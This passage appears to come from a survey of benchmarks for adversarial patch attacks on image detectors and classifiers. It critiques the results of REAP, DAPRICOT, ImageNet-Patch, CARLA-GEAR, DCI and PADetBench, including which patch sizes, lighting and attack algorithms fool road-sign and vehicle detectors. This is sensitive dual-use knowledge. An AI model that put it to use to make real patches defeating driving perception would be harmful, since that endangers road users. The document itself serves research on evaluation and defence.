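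They tested position and light separately. For position, they measured the distance between the corners of the rendered patch and the corners of the real one. The root mean square error was 1.13 for the perspective transform, 1.35 for an affine transform, and 1.72 when they only shifted and scaled the patch. For light, they first aligned the patches using hand-marked corners and then compared pixel values. The chosen relighting method had an error of 0.110 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 28 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They picked the 20th percentile because it gave the lowest error on these same 44 pairs, so the error on new scenes may be somewhat larger.

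Neither the main paper nor its appendices compare attack success on the real and the rendered patches, though the team had the photographs to do so. Running a detector on both halves of each pair would have shown whether the rendered patch fools it as often as the printed one. The comparison would have been rough, because a success rate near 40% on 44 images has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

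Corner and pixel errors can't replace that comparison. One alternative relighting method, which matches the average and spread of brightness, had a pixel error of 0.117, almost the same as the chosen method's 0.110. Yet when Hingun and colleagues tested patches against Faster R-CNN, mean average precision was 49.0% with the alternative and 53.2% with the chosen method. For small diamond-shaped signs, it was 33.0% and 53.3%. Two methods with similar pixel errors can therefore give considerably different estimates of how much harm a patch does.

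### Results on road signs

REAP counts an attack as successful if the detector misses the sign or gives it the wrong class. The attack success rate considers only signs that the detector gets right without a patch:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{signs detected without the patch but not with it}}{\text{signs detected without the patch}}$$

REAP's metric resembles that of Lian and colleagues, who compare recall with and without the attack, but REAP tracks each sign individually. If a patch hides five signs and causes the detector to find five others it had missed, recall doesn't change, but REAP still counts five successes.

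The tests used three detectors: Faster R-CNN, YOLOF, which works in a single pass, and DINO, a newer design based on transformers. The attacker had full access to the detector and made one patch for each class of sign. Hingun and colleagues argue that this is more realistic than making a new patch for every photograph, because an attacker could print many copies of one sticker. On the main version of REAP, the false negative rates were:

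| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO | Faster R-CNN, defended | YOLOF, defended | DINO, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% | 3.1% | 21.0% | 9.4% |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% | 3.8% | 22.5% | 1.8% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% | 6.1% | 27.1% | 1.2% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% | 13.9% | 57.7% | 3.6% |

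The smallest patch raises the false negative rate of the undefended detectors by 11 to 18 percentage points. "Defended" means adversarially trained.

For REAP-S, the paper's text reports a rise of 8 to 12 points, but its table shows rises of 23 to 32 points with the smallest patch. The miss rate rises from 20.2% to 50.5% for Faster R-CNN, from 17.1% to 48.6% for YOLOF, and from 12.8% to 36.2% for DINO. The attack success rates (ASR) in the same table support the larger figures. For Faster R-CNN, the share of signs found falls from 79.8% to 49.5%, a relative loss of 38%, which is close to the reported ASR of 39.2%.

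The patches do more damage on REAP-S than on REAP, although Hingun and colleagues expected REAP-S to be easier for the defender. One possible reason is that the attacker could optimise each patch on 50 images for REAP-S but only five for REAP. Another is that some REAP-S classes differ only in size, so mistaking a large diamond for a small one counts as an error.

They also compared REAP-S with the simpler kind of digital test common in earlier work. For this synthetic test, they pasted one clean drawing of each sign at random positions and small rotations onto street photographs, without relighting. They set the detectors' score thresholds so that both tests began with nearly the same false negative rate. The attack success rates on undefended detectors were:

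| Patch | Test | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | Synthetic signs | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| 10 × 10 inches | REAP-S | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | Synthetic signs | 88.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| 10 × 20 inches | REAP-S | 56.1% | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | Synthetic signs | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | REAP-S | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |

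The gap is especially wide for stop signs, where the smallest patch succeeds against Faster R-CNN 97.5% of the time on the synthetic sign and 27.7% on real ones. Against YOLOF, the success rate is 100% on synthetic signs for seven of the 11 classes, but ranges from 25% to 89% for the same classes on REAP-S. The synthetic test also depends heavily on its settings. Changing the range of rotations used to compute the patch moved the success rate by 20 to 40 percentage points for many signs.

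The synthetic test is easier because its signs are uniform and brightly lit, and because the attacker optimises the patch on the same drawing that appears in the test. In REAP-S, the patch has to work on signs the attacker has not seen. The 34-point gap for Faster R-CNN therefore reflects both the difficulty of real scenes and the difficulty of generalising from 50 images.

Hingun and colleagues switched off only the relighting on REAP-S, and the ASR rose by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF. Simplifying the perspective transform had much less effect. When the software only shifted and scaled the patch, mean average precision fell by about 3 points for Faster R-CNN and 1 for YOLOF, compared with 14 and 17 without relighting. A digital test that pastes bright patches into dim scenes will therefore make attacks look stronger than they are. Errors in REAP's own relighting also matter.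 Using the 5th and 95th percentiles instead of the 20th and 80th lowers mean average precision by about 6 points for both detectors, which for Faster R-CNN is over a third of the effect of removing relighting.

### Whether patches are a smaller threat than believed

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks on road signs are less effective than earlier work suggested, and that adversarial training may be enough to stop them. The first claim depends on the size of the patch. They chose their largest patch, two pieces of 10 by 20 inches, because it is about as large as those in earlier studies of stop signs. With this patch, the ASR on REAP-S is 82% to 86%, which they acknowledge is similar to the earlier results. REAP's new finding is that smaller patches are much less effective. They argue that large patches are likely to attract attention, but a driverless car has no driver to notice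 them.

The assumed size of the signs matters for the same reason. In REAP-S, a 10-inch square patch covers about 23% of a small rectangular sign, 9% of a medium one and 6% of a large one, and its success rates against Faster R-CNN are 62%, 34% and 10%, respectively. These signs also differ in other ways, but a patch that covers more of a sign will generally do more harm. On a stop sign assumed to be 36 inches wide, the patch covers 9% of the surface. If the sign in the photograph is really 24 inches wide, a real patch would cover 21% of it, and REAP would draw the patch too small. On a 48-inch sign, REAP would draw the patch too large.

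The averages also hide large differences between classes, so no single percentage describes the risk to traffic signs. The 39.2% for Faster R-CNN is an unweighted mean over the 11 classes, in which 133 pentagons count as much as 7,971 circles. Weighted by the number of signs, the mean is about 32%. Rates for individual classes range from 4% for upside-down triangles to 89% for small diamonds.

REAP-S may also miss dangerous errors. Its classes distinguish signs only by shape and size, so a patch that makes a detector mistake one round speed-limit sign for another would not count as a success. The main version, which has 100 classes, is better for testing this.

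#### The strength of the attacks

The tests used only two attack algorithms, RP2 and DPatch. RP2 is designed to make the detector mislabel the sign, while DPatch also targets the position of the box and the objectness score. Hingun and colleagues ran each with two optimisation methods, found no significant difference between the attacks' performance, and used one version of DPatch for the main results. Yet in the appendix, the best version of RP2 had an ASR of 48.0% against undefended YOLOF, compared with 38.9% for the version of DPatch in the main results. The best combination of attack and optimisation method also had a higher ASR than that version of DPatch against Faster R-CNN, by 2 points, and DINO, by nearly 4.

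The attacker also had only five images to work with (50 for REAP-S). Hingun and colleagues accept that more might help, but they wanted to keep enough images for the test. A real attacker could collect thousands of photographs of stop signs.

The researchers tried adding random colour changes or noise while computing the patches, to make them work on more signs. This barely changed the results, and the false negative rate of undefended Faster R-CNN stayed between 15.4% and 16.1%. They also let the attacker make a separate patch for every sign in REAP-S, knowing exactly how the software would render it, which no real attacker could do. Against the adversarially trained models, the ASR rose from 5.1% to 16.0% for Faster R-CNN, from 17.7% to 28.2% for YOLOF, and from 0.1% to 2.7% for DINO.

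Hingun and colleagues treat these higher rates as an upper limit for any attack, which would be correct if the attacker had found the best possible patch for every sign. But they ran the optimisation for 100 steps instead of the usual 1,000 to reduce computation, so a longer or better attack could exceed that limit. They note that the large relative increase could mean existing attack algorithms are far from optimal.

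They also tested patches made on other models. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so a transfer attack that beats the direct attack suggests the direct attack is weak. Most transfer attacks did worse than the direct attack, as expected. But patches made on the defended YOLOF fooled the defended Faster R-CNN on 7.0% of signs, compared with 5.1% for patches made on the defended Faster R-CNN itself. The difference is small, but it suggests the direct attack had not found the best patch.

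#### A detector that improves when attacked

Oddly, the adversarially trained DINO does better on signs with patches. Its false negative rate on REAP falls from 9.4% without a patch to 1.8% with the smallest one. Hingun and colleagues suspect that the model has overfitted to some adversarial patches. It saw many signs with such patches during training, so it may have learned to associate them with traffic signs. If so, its low error rate would be weak evidence that it can handle patches that look different.

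To investigate, the researchers covered the signs completely with a 50-inch patch. This fooled the undefended detectors over 99% of the time, but the defended DINO on only 66% of REAP-S signs. A detector can still correctly classify a sign as an octagon when its face is hidden, because the outline remains visible. On the main version of REAP, where shape is not enough to tell the classes apart, the patch fooled the defended DINO 78% of the time. The visible outline therefore explains part of the apparent robustness on REAP-S, but not why the model does better with small patches on either version.

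Hingun and colleagues tentatively conclude that the defended models are robust on this task and call for further research. Even this conclusion seems premature for the defended DINO. A convincing test would use patches of several unfamiliar styles, along with plain stickers of the same size. The published tables compare adversarial patches only with bare signs, so they don't show how much of the damage comes from the pattern rather than from covering part of the sign.

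### Green screens in place of printed patches

DAPRICOT, short for Dynamic APRICOT, uses a physical placeholder to mark the patch's position and size, so neither has to be guessed. *Scenarios*, part of the documentation for the test software Armory, describes photographs of real scenes that contain a green screen. The software replaces the green area with any digital patch and adjusts the patch's appearance using recorded information about the natural light. An attacker can therefore redesign the patch for each new defence, which is impossible with the printed patches in APRICOT.

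DAPRICOT's photographs cover 15 scenes, each with three shapes of green screen, three distances, three heights and three camera angles. All combinations would make 1,215 images, and Armory gives the total as over 1,000. Every attack can use the same views, so researchers can compare attacks under matching conditions, which APRICOT does not allow. DAPRICOT has far fewer scenes than REAP, but users can break down the results by distance or angle.

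The task is to make Faster R-CNN detect the patch as a chosen COCO object. Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* gives results for two attacks on 100 test images. Masked PGD repeatedly adjusts the pixels inside the patch area to push the detector towards the chosen object. Robust DPatch modifies DPatch to withstand changes such as different lighting. "Target success" is the rate at which the attack makes the detector report the chosen object.

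| Attack | Target success, no defence | Target success, JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Robust DPatch | 0.56 | 0.61 |

With the same photographs and detector, the choice of attack changes the result by 43 percentage points. Judging the threat from one or two algorithms, as in the REAP results, is therefore risky. A defender who tested a detector only with Robust DPatch could be misled, because the detector would appear to resist nearly half of all attacks.

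The compression does not help against either attack. The slight rise for Robust DPatch could easily be chance, with only 100 images from at most 15 scenes.

### Ten ready-made patches for image classifiers

Computing a patch takes time and careful tuning, and a badly tuned attack makes a model look safer than it is. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) therefore provides ten finished patches for testing image classifiers. Each is designed to make a classifier output one label, such as "banana", "cup" or "electric guitar". The software pastes every patch onto the same 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for image classification, to produce 50,000 test images.

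The patches in ImageNet-Patch measure 50 by 50 pixels in images of 224 by 224, about 5% of the area. The software rotates each patch by up to 22.5° and shifts it by up to 68 pixels from the centre in each direction. It doesn't adjust the size, perspective or lighting, and it places the patch without regard to the objects in the scene. ImageNet-Patch is therefore closer to a plain digital test than to REAP. Its advantage is speed, because the user only has to run the classifier.

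To make patches that work on many models, Pintor and colleagues optimised each one against the classifiers AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet at once. They summed the models' errors over 20 training photographs and random positions and rotations, and adjusted the patch to push every model towards the target label. They then tested 127 models and reported accuracy on clean images, accuracy with the patch, and the share of images that received the target label.

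The last two figures can lead to very different conclusions. On ResNet18, one of the three models used to make the patches, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 28.9%, and 43.1% of the images received the target label. On MobileNet, which was not used to make them, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 54.1%, but only 1.7% received the target label. Three adversarially trained models lost 13 to 16 points of accuracy, while the patches produced the target label in at most 0.5% of cases. Reporting only targeted success would make these models seem almost immune, although the patches cause many other errors.

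Pintor and colleagues also tested the models with randomly generated patches, which gives a baseline for the effect of covering part of the picture. A model's clean accuracy predicted its accuracy fairly well under random patches, but less well under optimised ones. Under the optimised patches, adversarially trained models kept more of their accuracy than their clean performance would suggest, while models trained to cope with ordinary image distortions showed no general advantage.

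Pintor and colleagues describe the test as a first, approximate check, because the patches are transfer attacks on nearly every model a user might try. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) tested the same ten patches on ten classifiers. Targeted success was 46.1% on ResNet-18, 7.0% on the larger ResNet-50, and only 0.7% on the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny. Kumar and Agarwal see this as evidence that transformers are more resilient. But all ten patches were optimised on older convolutional networks, which process images differently, so the low rates may only reflect poor transfer, as with APRICOT's patches on newer detectors.

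Kumar and Agarwal also added artificial noise to the patched images. Targeted success rose from 46% to between 77% and 78% on ResNet-18, depending on the type of noise, and from 7% to between 28% and 30% on ResNet-50. On Swin-Tiny it reached at most 10.8%. Dimmer light weakens attacks in REAP, but these results show that other realistic disturbances can strengthen them. Noise may obscure the real object more than it harms the bold pattern of the patch. Accuracy also fell sharply, for example from 29.8% with the patch alone to between 1.6% and 3.4% with noise added on ResNet-18. That drop is harder to interpret, because noise alone also causes errors and the published comparison doesn't include noisy images without a patch. The rise in targeted success is better evidence of a combined effect, since noise alone would rarely make a classifier choose the patch's target label.

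## Running many attacks in one driving simulator

REAP can only add flat patches to existing photographs. A simulator generates the whole image, so a tester can also cover an entire car with a pattern, view it from every side, and change a sunny noon to a foggy night. The tester can still use exactly the same views for every attack.

However, the choice of detectors is a weak point. The largest of these benchmarks, PADetBench, tests finished patterns from published attacks on detectors that most of the patterns were not designed to fool. A low score may mean that a pattern fails under realistic conditions, or only that it doesn't transfer to that detector.

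### What CARLA can fix and repeat

The simulator benchmarks described here all use CARLA, an open driving simulator that runs on the game engine Unreal. The tester picks a town, sets the position of the sun and the amount of cloud, fog and rain, and places cameras or other sensors such as radar. Traffic and pedestrians appear at random, but a starting number, the seed, determines the random choices. With the same seed and settings, the tester can recreate a scene and change a single thing in it.

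CARLA also tracks the position of every object, which saves most of the work of labelling. It can output the depth and object type of each pixel directly. Drawing boxes around visible objects takes more effort, because CARLA lists all the objects in the town, whether or not the camera can see them, and the software has to estimate which ones are in view.

In *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022), from Intel and MITRE, compare three ways of adding a patch to a CARLA scene. (A different team wrote *Segment and Complete*.) A patch pasted onto the finished image has no shadow on it, even on a shady pavement. A colour correction like DAPRICOT's makes the patch blend in better but leaves visible flaws. In the third method, CARLA applies the pattern to a surface in the scene before rendering the image, so the patch receives the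 same shadows and reflections as its surroundings. Liu and colleagues describe DAPRICOT as a CARLA dataset, but Armory's documentation describes it as photographs of real scenes.

Their own tool has two parts. A "data saver" reads a configuration file, runs the simulation and records the images, and an "annotator" produces the labels. Cameras can stand still, ride on a vehicle or a pedestrian, or move along a line, and the tester can make them rotate or shake. Three examples show what such control is good for:

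- In one scene, a child walks past a wall that carries a patch designed to confuse a tracking model, which follows a person from frame to frame. A patch computed on a single video worked poorly on new ones. Patches computed on five and then ten varied videos worked progressively better.
- One defence removes the background, and the patch with it. It worked while the camera stood still, but failed when the camera moved slightly. To run the second test, the team only had to add camera shake to the configuration file.
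- Another defence looks for colours and fine detail that are unusual in natural scenes. It found the patch in low-resolution images like those used to train it. At high resolution it marked the wrong places and raised many false alarms.

These demonstrations use single scenes, so they show how a defence can fail but not how often. They are useful for finding the cause of a failure because the simulator can change the camera's motion and keep everything else the same. Outdoors, refilming the wall with a moving camera would also change the light and the passers-by.

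CARLA's renderer, unlike REAP's, is not differentiable, which is an important disadvantage for attackers. CARLA-GEAR and the DCI dataset get around this in different ways.

### Patches on billboards and trucks

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *CARLA-GEAR*, present a tool that generates driving datasets with patches on roadside billboards or on the back of a truck. For a billboard, it works as follows:

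1. The tester chooses the billboard and sets the area in which the test car may appear, the number of other road users, and the seed.
2. With the billboard blank, CARLA puts the test car and the traffic at random positions within these limits. It saves the image, the labels and the exact positions of camera and billboard, clears the road, and starts again.
3. The attack software projects a digital patch onto the billboard in the saved images and adjusts it to maximise the model's error. This projection is differentiable, and the saved positions make it accurate.
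4. The tester loads the finished patch into CARLA, which renders it on the billboard in a new set of images.

The attacker designs the patch using a simplified version of the scene, but the test uses CARLA's full rendering. A second set of images with a blank billboard shows how well the model performs without an attack.

The tool covers four tasks: drawing boxes around objects, locating them in 3D with two cameras, labelling every pixel by type, and estimating depth from one camera. APRICOT supports only the first. The tool's labels use the formats of well-known driving and object datasets, so existing evaluation programs work without changes. Because the tool records the billboard's exact position, testers can check pixel by pixel whether a defence has masked the patch. For APRICOT, annotators had to draw the patch masks by hand.

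Nesti and colleagues used the datasets to compare four methods that detect or mask patches. They found that a defence can perform differently when applied to simulated driving scenes, and they recommend testing defences in scenes similar to those where they will operate.

CARLA-GEAR's patches are white-box attacks made for the model under test, so poor transfer can't explain a low success rate. But each model is tested with its own patch, so if the optimisation goes badly for one model, that model will look safer than it is. The attack method is also specific to the scene, so a strong result at one billboard doesn't show that the same patch would work on another street.

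Armory, the test software that includes DAPRICOT, has its own CARLA datasets. Some of the published baselines for them use only 20 test items, so each item changes a success rate by five percentage points, and a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. Exact control over the scene doesn't reduce this error, so a benchmark needs many different scenes as well as scenes that can be repeated exactly.

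### One car with three adversarial paint schemes

*Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset called DCI, for "Discrete and Continuous Instant-level". The discrete part shows a car from 40 angles and 15 distances at more than 20,000 positions. The continuous part follows seven traffic scenes, such as a car leaving a car park, under three conditions: clear noon, clear night and a wet, cloudy sunset.

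CARLA renders only the street. A differentiable "neural renderer" draws the car, and the software then pastes it into the CARLA image. Because the renderer is differentiable, the attacker can optimise the car's paint directly. Earlier work gave the renderer only the positions of the car and camera, so the car looked equally bright by day and by night. Zhang and colleagues also pass on the colour, strength and direction of the light. The method still resembles a rendered benchmark with an artificial background. For example, the shadow of a nearby building would probably not fall on the car.

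They tested three attacks that cover a car with an adversarial pattern, called FCA, DAS and ASA, on one car model and three detectors. Average precision (AP) for the car on the discrete part was:

| Car surface | YOLOv3 | YOLOv6 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.4% | 73.4% | 56.8% |
| FCA | 56.8% | 68.4% | 47.2% |
| DAS | 57.4% | 65.7% | 50.5% |
| ASA | 41.6% | 65.7% | 44.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ASA is about twice as effective as the other two, because it lowers AP by 14.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7.7 for FCA and 7.3 for DAS. Most of that lead comes from YOLOv3, and with so few detectors, a single one can determine the ranking. On YOLOv6, ASA and DAS are level, and on Faster R-CNN, ASA is only 2.4 points ahead of FCA.

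Their table contradicts another of their conclusions, that results within a scene were similar in different weather. In one scene with a car driving straight ahead, ASA cut YOLOv3's AP from 75% to 27% at noon, from 75% to 53% at sunset, and only from 80% to 77% at night. An attacker who tested only at noon would think the pattern highly effective, even though it barely works at night. In a scene with a car turning left at noon, all three patterns helped YOLOv3 find the car, raising AP from 42% with the original surface to between 56% and 70%.

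*Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the study, lists the average loss for each scene. However, the losses in its table are one row out of line with the scene names. For example, the first row is labelled as the traffic-circle scene but repeats the losses on the discrete part, and the negative loss for YOLOv3 listed beside a stationary scene belongs to the left turn. It is safer to recalculate the losses from the AP figures.

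The longer version also explains that the attacker computed the patterns on the discrete part, which also produced the overall results. Those results therefore show how the patterns work on scenes the attacker has already used, so the seven continuous scenes are a fairer test. Neither version identifies the detector used to compute the patterns. If it was YOLOv3, that detector's large drop in performance may only show that it faced a white-box attack while the others faced transfer attacks.

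Both versions suggest that attack methods may be approaching a limit, because the three patterns gave similar precision-recall curves in the car-park scene. Three attacks on one car are weak evidence. The original surface is also the only control, so the test doesn't show how much an unusual but non-adversarial paint scheme would harm detection.

Other researchers can't easily check any of this because the data are not public, though Jiang and colleagues say they will share them on request. In practice, DCI is more a published comparison than a shared benchmark.

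### PADetBench: the same 7,200 views for every attack

Lian and colleagues presented PADetBench in 2024 with 20 attacks, eight against vehicle detection and 12 against person detection. The 2025 journal version has 23 attacks. The benchmark runs them against 48 detectors, all trained on COCO, of which 40 are convolutional networks and eight use transformers.

For each attack, CARLA generates one image for every combination of six factors:

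| Factor | Number of settings |
|---|---|
| Object (for example, which car) | 3 |
| Weather | 10 |
| Height of the camera, as an angle | 2 |
| Direction from which the camera sees the object | 8 |
| Distance | 5 |
| Place in the town | 3 |

This gives

$$3 \times 10 \times 2 \times 8 \times 5 \times 3 = 7{,}200$$

images. The next attack gets the same 7,200 views with a different pattern.

The 7,200 images cover only three objects in three places, with 800 views of each of the nine combinations. The results show in detail how angle, distance and weather affect an attack on these objects, but they are less useful for predicting how it would perform on a different car in a different street.

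To add a new attack, a researcher imports its pattern into Unreal and runs the published code to generate the images, labels and scores. Testers can extend the standard set using the tools' more than ten environments and over 40 models each of vehicles and pedestrians. The study also includes smaller sets of 100 images, each of which varies a single factor, such as distance. In these sets, one image changes the result by one percentage point, so small differences between attacks mean little.

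#### The success measure and its controls

PADetBench measures attack success as the relative loss, $1 - M_{attack}/M_{clean}$, normally with average recall as $M$. The same formula works with AP, which the journal version lists in full. The detector ATSS has an AP of 83.0% for clean cars and 23.1% for cars covered with the pattern from ACTIVE, the strongest vehicle attack. The success rate is

$$1 - \frac{0.231}{0.830} \approx 72\%$$

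Every attack is also compared with two controls, the same object without a pattern and the same object covered with random noise. With noise, ATSS has an AP of 47.7%, which is a "success rate" of 43% under the formula. Random noise lowers ATSS's AP by more than half as much as ACTIVE does.

The noise control changes how some of the other results look. The last two columns below apply the formula to the published AP figures for cars:

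| Detector | AP, clean | AP, noise | AP, ACTIVE | ASR, noise | ASR, ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 63.6% | 11.4% | 4.8% | 82% | 92% |
| Faster R-CNN | 77.2% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 51% | 82% |
| ATSS | 83.0% | 47.7% | 23.1% | 43% | 72% |
| DDQ | 80.9% | 55.0% | 45.7% | 32% | 44% |
| EfficientNet | 88.1% | 71.1% | 50.6% | 19% | 43% |
| YOLOv8 | 92.9% | 79.1% | 76.1% | 15% | 18% |
| YOLOv7 | 90.6% | 77.4% | 76.2% | 15% | 16% |

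On YOLOv7, ACTIVE does barely more harm than noise. Of the other seven vehicle attacks, one does as much harm as noise and six do less. On ATSS, five of the eight attacks do less harm than noise. Success rates quoted from PADetBench should therefore appear next to the noise figure for the same detector. Noise scores 15% on YOLOv7, so without that figure, an attack with the same score would look modestly successful.

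#### Recall as the main measure

Lian and colleagues use recall as the main measure because it counts missed objects directly. Unlike AP, it ignores false boxes elsewhere in the image, but it can hide an attack's effect. In a 100-image set with camera positions all around the car, the transformer detector DAB-DETR finds every car covered with the ACTIVE pattern, so the attack has a success rate of zero. On the main set, the same pattern cuts the detector's AP from 83.8% to 19.4%. The difference in images is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A more likely reason is that average recall, as researchers usually compute it for COCO detectors, counts a box even if its confidence is very low. DAB-DETR proposes hundreds of boxes per image, and one of them will often fit the car.

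A working system discards boxes below a set confidence, so it could miss cars that count as found in this calculation. This may also explain why Lian and colleagues single out DDQ, another transformer detector, as robust, even though ACTIVE removes 44% of its AP. To find out what a particular system would miss, a tester should calculate recall at that system's own threshold and report AP as well.

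#### Cars, people and road signs

Lian and colleagues report that vehicle attacks cut average recall by up to 50%, while person attacks cut it by less than 20%. They also report success rates above 70% for ACTIVE, a vehicle attack. The two vehicle figures agree only if the 50% means percentage points. For example, a fall in recall from 70% to 20% is a loss of 50 points and a success rate of 71%. Some other vehicle attacks never exceed a 20% success rate, and most work poorly against newer detectors, such as recent YOLO models.

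The person attacks look even weaker across all 48 detectors. The journal version gives median success rates for ten of these attacks, ranging from 0% to 7%. AdvTexture, a repeating pattern for clothes, has the highest. Some attacks have negative rates on some detectors, meaning that the detector finds more people when the pattern is present. Lian and colleagues suggest that a garish pattern can make the person stand out to the detector.

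They attribute the difference between cars and people mainly to the design of the attacks. The stronger vehicle attacks account for the object's three-dimensional shape, while most person attacks are flat patches that work only from certain angles. A small experiment with three attacks and two detectors partly supports this. Covering the person's whole surface with the pattern lowered detection by a further 3 to 7 percentage points. Even then, the best result was a drop from 87% to 74%, so limited coverage can't be the whole explanation. The patches also weren't designed to fool most of the 48 detectors.

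The road-sign test in the journal version, which includes RP2, shows how much this can matter. The imported RP2 pattern lowered recall by no more than 7.4 percentage points on any of the 48 detectors. In the REAP tests, Hingun and colleagues computed new RP2 patches for the detector they were attacking and reached a success rate of 48% in one test. The two benchmarks also differ in their images and scoring, so the gap has more than one cause, but the PADetBench result does not show that RP2 is harmless.

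#### Why the scores differ from the original papers

Many attacks do much worse in PADetBench than in the papers that introduced them. Lian and colleagues suggest this may be because the benchmark uses newer and more robust detectors, and because its conditions are more varied and difficult. To investigate the second explanation, they repeated tests from the ACTIVE paper without rain, snow, fog, night or long distances. The results were within two percentage points of the published ones.

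The journal version describes this experiment in an appendix, and its tables allow a comparison with the full benchmark for two detectors. The full benchmark figures are AP, and this experiment's figures appear to be too, though the table doesn't name the measure.

| Detector | Test | Clean | Noise | ACTIVE | Loss under ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7 | ACTIVE paper | 93% | 86% | 42% | 55% |
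| YOLOv7 | Repeated, easier conditions | 93% | 85% | 41% | 56% |
| YOLOv7 | Full benchmark | 91% | 77% | 76% | 16% |
| PVT | ACTIVE paper | 89% | 78% | 52% | 42% |
| PVT | Repeated, easier conditions | 89% | 78% | 51% | 43% |
| PVT | Full benchmark | 83% | 72% | 36% | 57% |

The explanation seems to hold for YOLOv7. With the same pattern and detector, the loss drops from 56% to 16% under the full range of conditions. YOLOv7 still finds clean cars almost as well, so the harder conditions mainly weaken the pattern. This fits the REAP results, where patches in dim light did less harm than brightly pasted ones.

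By contrast, the ACTIVE pattern does more damage to PVT in the full benchmark than under the easier conditions. This is an exception to Lian and colleagues' argument that comprehensive conditions expose how ineffective existing attacks are. Perhaps bad weather weakens both the pattern and the detector, and which effect is larger depends on the detector. The two tests may also have used different versions of PVT.

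#### What a low score can mean

PADetBench uses CARLA to render existing attack patterns in new conditions. The attacker computed each pattern once, usually years earlier and for another detector. If a pattern fools its original detector in the simulator but not YOLOv8, it has failed to transfer between detectors. If it fails on its original detector too, the cause is either the new conditions or a change to the pattern during import into CARLA. An average over 48 detectors combines all of these cases.

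A tester can separate them by adding two runs on the same views. The first uses the old pattern on its original detector. The second uses a new pattern, computed by the same attack method for the detector under test. If only the new pattern fools that detector, the method still works but the old pattern doesn't transfer. CARLA-GEAR is set up for white-box tests of this kind, while PADetBench scores finished patterns.

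PADetBench therefore ranks detectors by their resistance to existing patterns. YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 do well against ACTIVE but, as with APRICOT, this doesn't show how well they would resist a pattern made for them. The ranking is more useful to a defender facing an attacker who copies a published design and doesn't know which detector the target uses.

### From missed objects to driving errors

All the results so far concern single images, but a car's behaviour depends on a sequence of them. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h and its detector can recognise the sign from 30 metres away. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 19 metres to stop. If an attack makes the detector miss the sign in every second image, recall is about 50%, but the car still detects the sign almost immediately and can stop in time. Recall is also about 50% if the detector misses the sign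 in every image until the car is 15 metres away, but then the car brakes too late and runs past the sign.

A simulator can test this difference safely, because the software can drive the simulated car based on what it detects. Earlier work in this direction includes a 2019 study, mentioned by Liu and colleagues, that used CARLA to test an attack on stop signs in driving scenarios, and DeepBillboard, cited by Nesti and colleagues, which attacks models that control a car directly from camera images. Later tests that score driving as well as detection include November 2025 attacks on agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software. In March 2026, Fernandez and colleagues compared the driving models Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD.

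A driving test needs the same controls as a detection test. The car should drive each route several times with a blank surface, with random noise and with the adversarial pattern, because driving software can also crash or run a stop sign without any attack. The result also depends on the rest of the system, since software that keeps a sign in memory after it disappears from view may tolerate more missed detections than software that reacts to each image separately. A collision rate therefore applies only to one combination of detector, driving software and route, and testers should report the detector's own errors alongside it.

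## Testing printed patches under fixed physical conditions

In a simulator, every patch can appear in the same spot and the same light. A laboratory can come close with real objects if a written protocol fixes the materials, positions and scoring before anyone takes a photograph. Kurakin and colleagues deliberately left light, angle and distance uncontrolled in 2016, and APRICOT's volunteers chose how to photograph their patches. Protocols from 2025 and 2026 control far more, but they rarely include enough independent trials to estimate how often a printed patch would succeed.

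Four set-ups illustrate most of the choices. Bagley and colleagues display patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures. *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) tests printed patches on a stop sign viewed by a QCar, a small research vehicle with its own camera and computer. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tests printed decals on die-cast model vehicles photographed from above. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses photographs of 30 printed patches to test defences, as part of the larger APDE benchmark.

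| Study | Object | Pattern | Positions | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagley and colleagues | Six cardboard figures | On a screen | 2 to 9 m, 45° to each side, 20° up and down | Black screen, random noise | Highest detection score per frame, averaged |
| D’Urso and colleagues | Stop sign | Printed | Five distances from 0.30 to 0.90 m | Bare sign, white and black squares | Change in average confidence |
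| Shrestha and colleagues | Two model vehicles | Printed | Nearly overhead, equivalent to 12 to 49 m | Bare vehicle | Share of detections lost |
| Zheng and colleagues | People | Printed | 3, 6 and 9 m, −90° to 90° | Detector without a defence | Average precision |

### The pattern and the print

Most attacks rely on assumptions about printing rather than measurements of the printer that will produce the patch. For example, Thys and colleagues keep the patch's colours close to a fixed list of printable ones. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, instead push the patch's average brightness towards the middle of the scale, require a minimum amount of variation and smooth the pattern.

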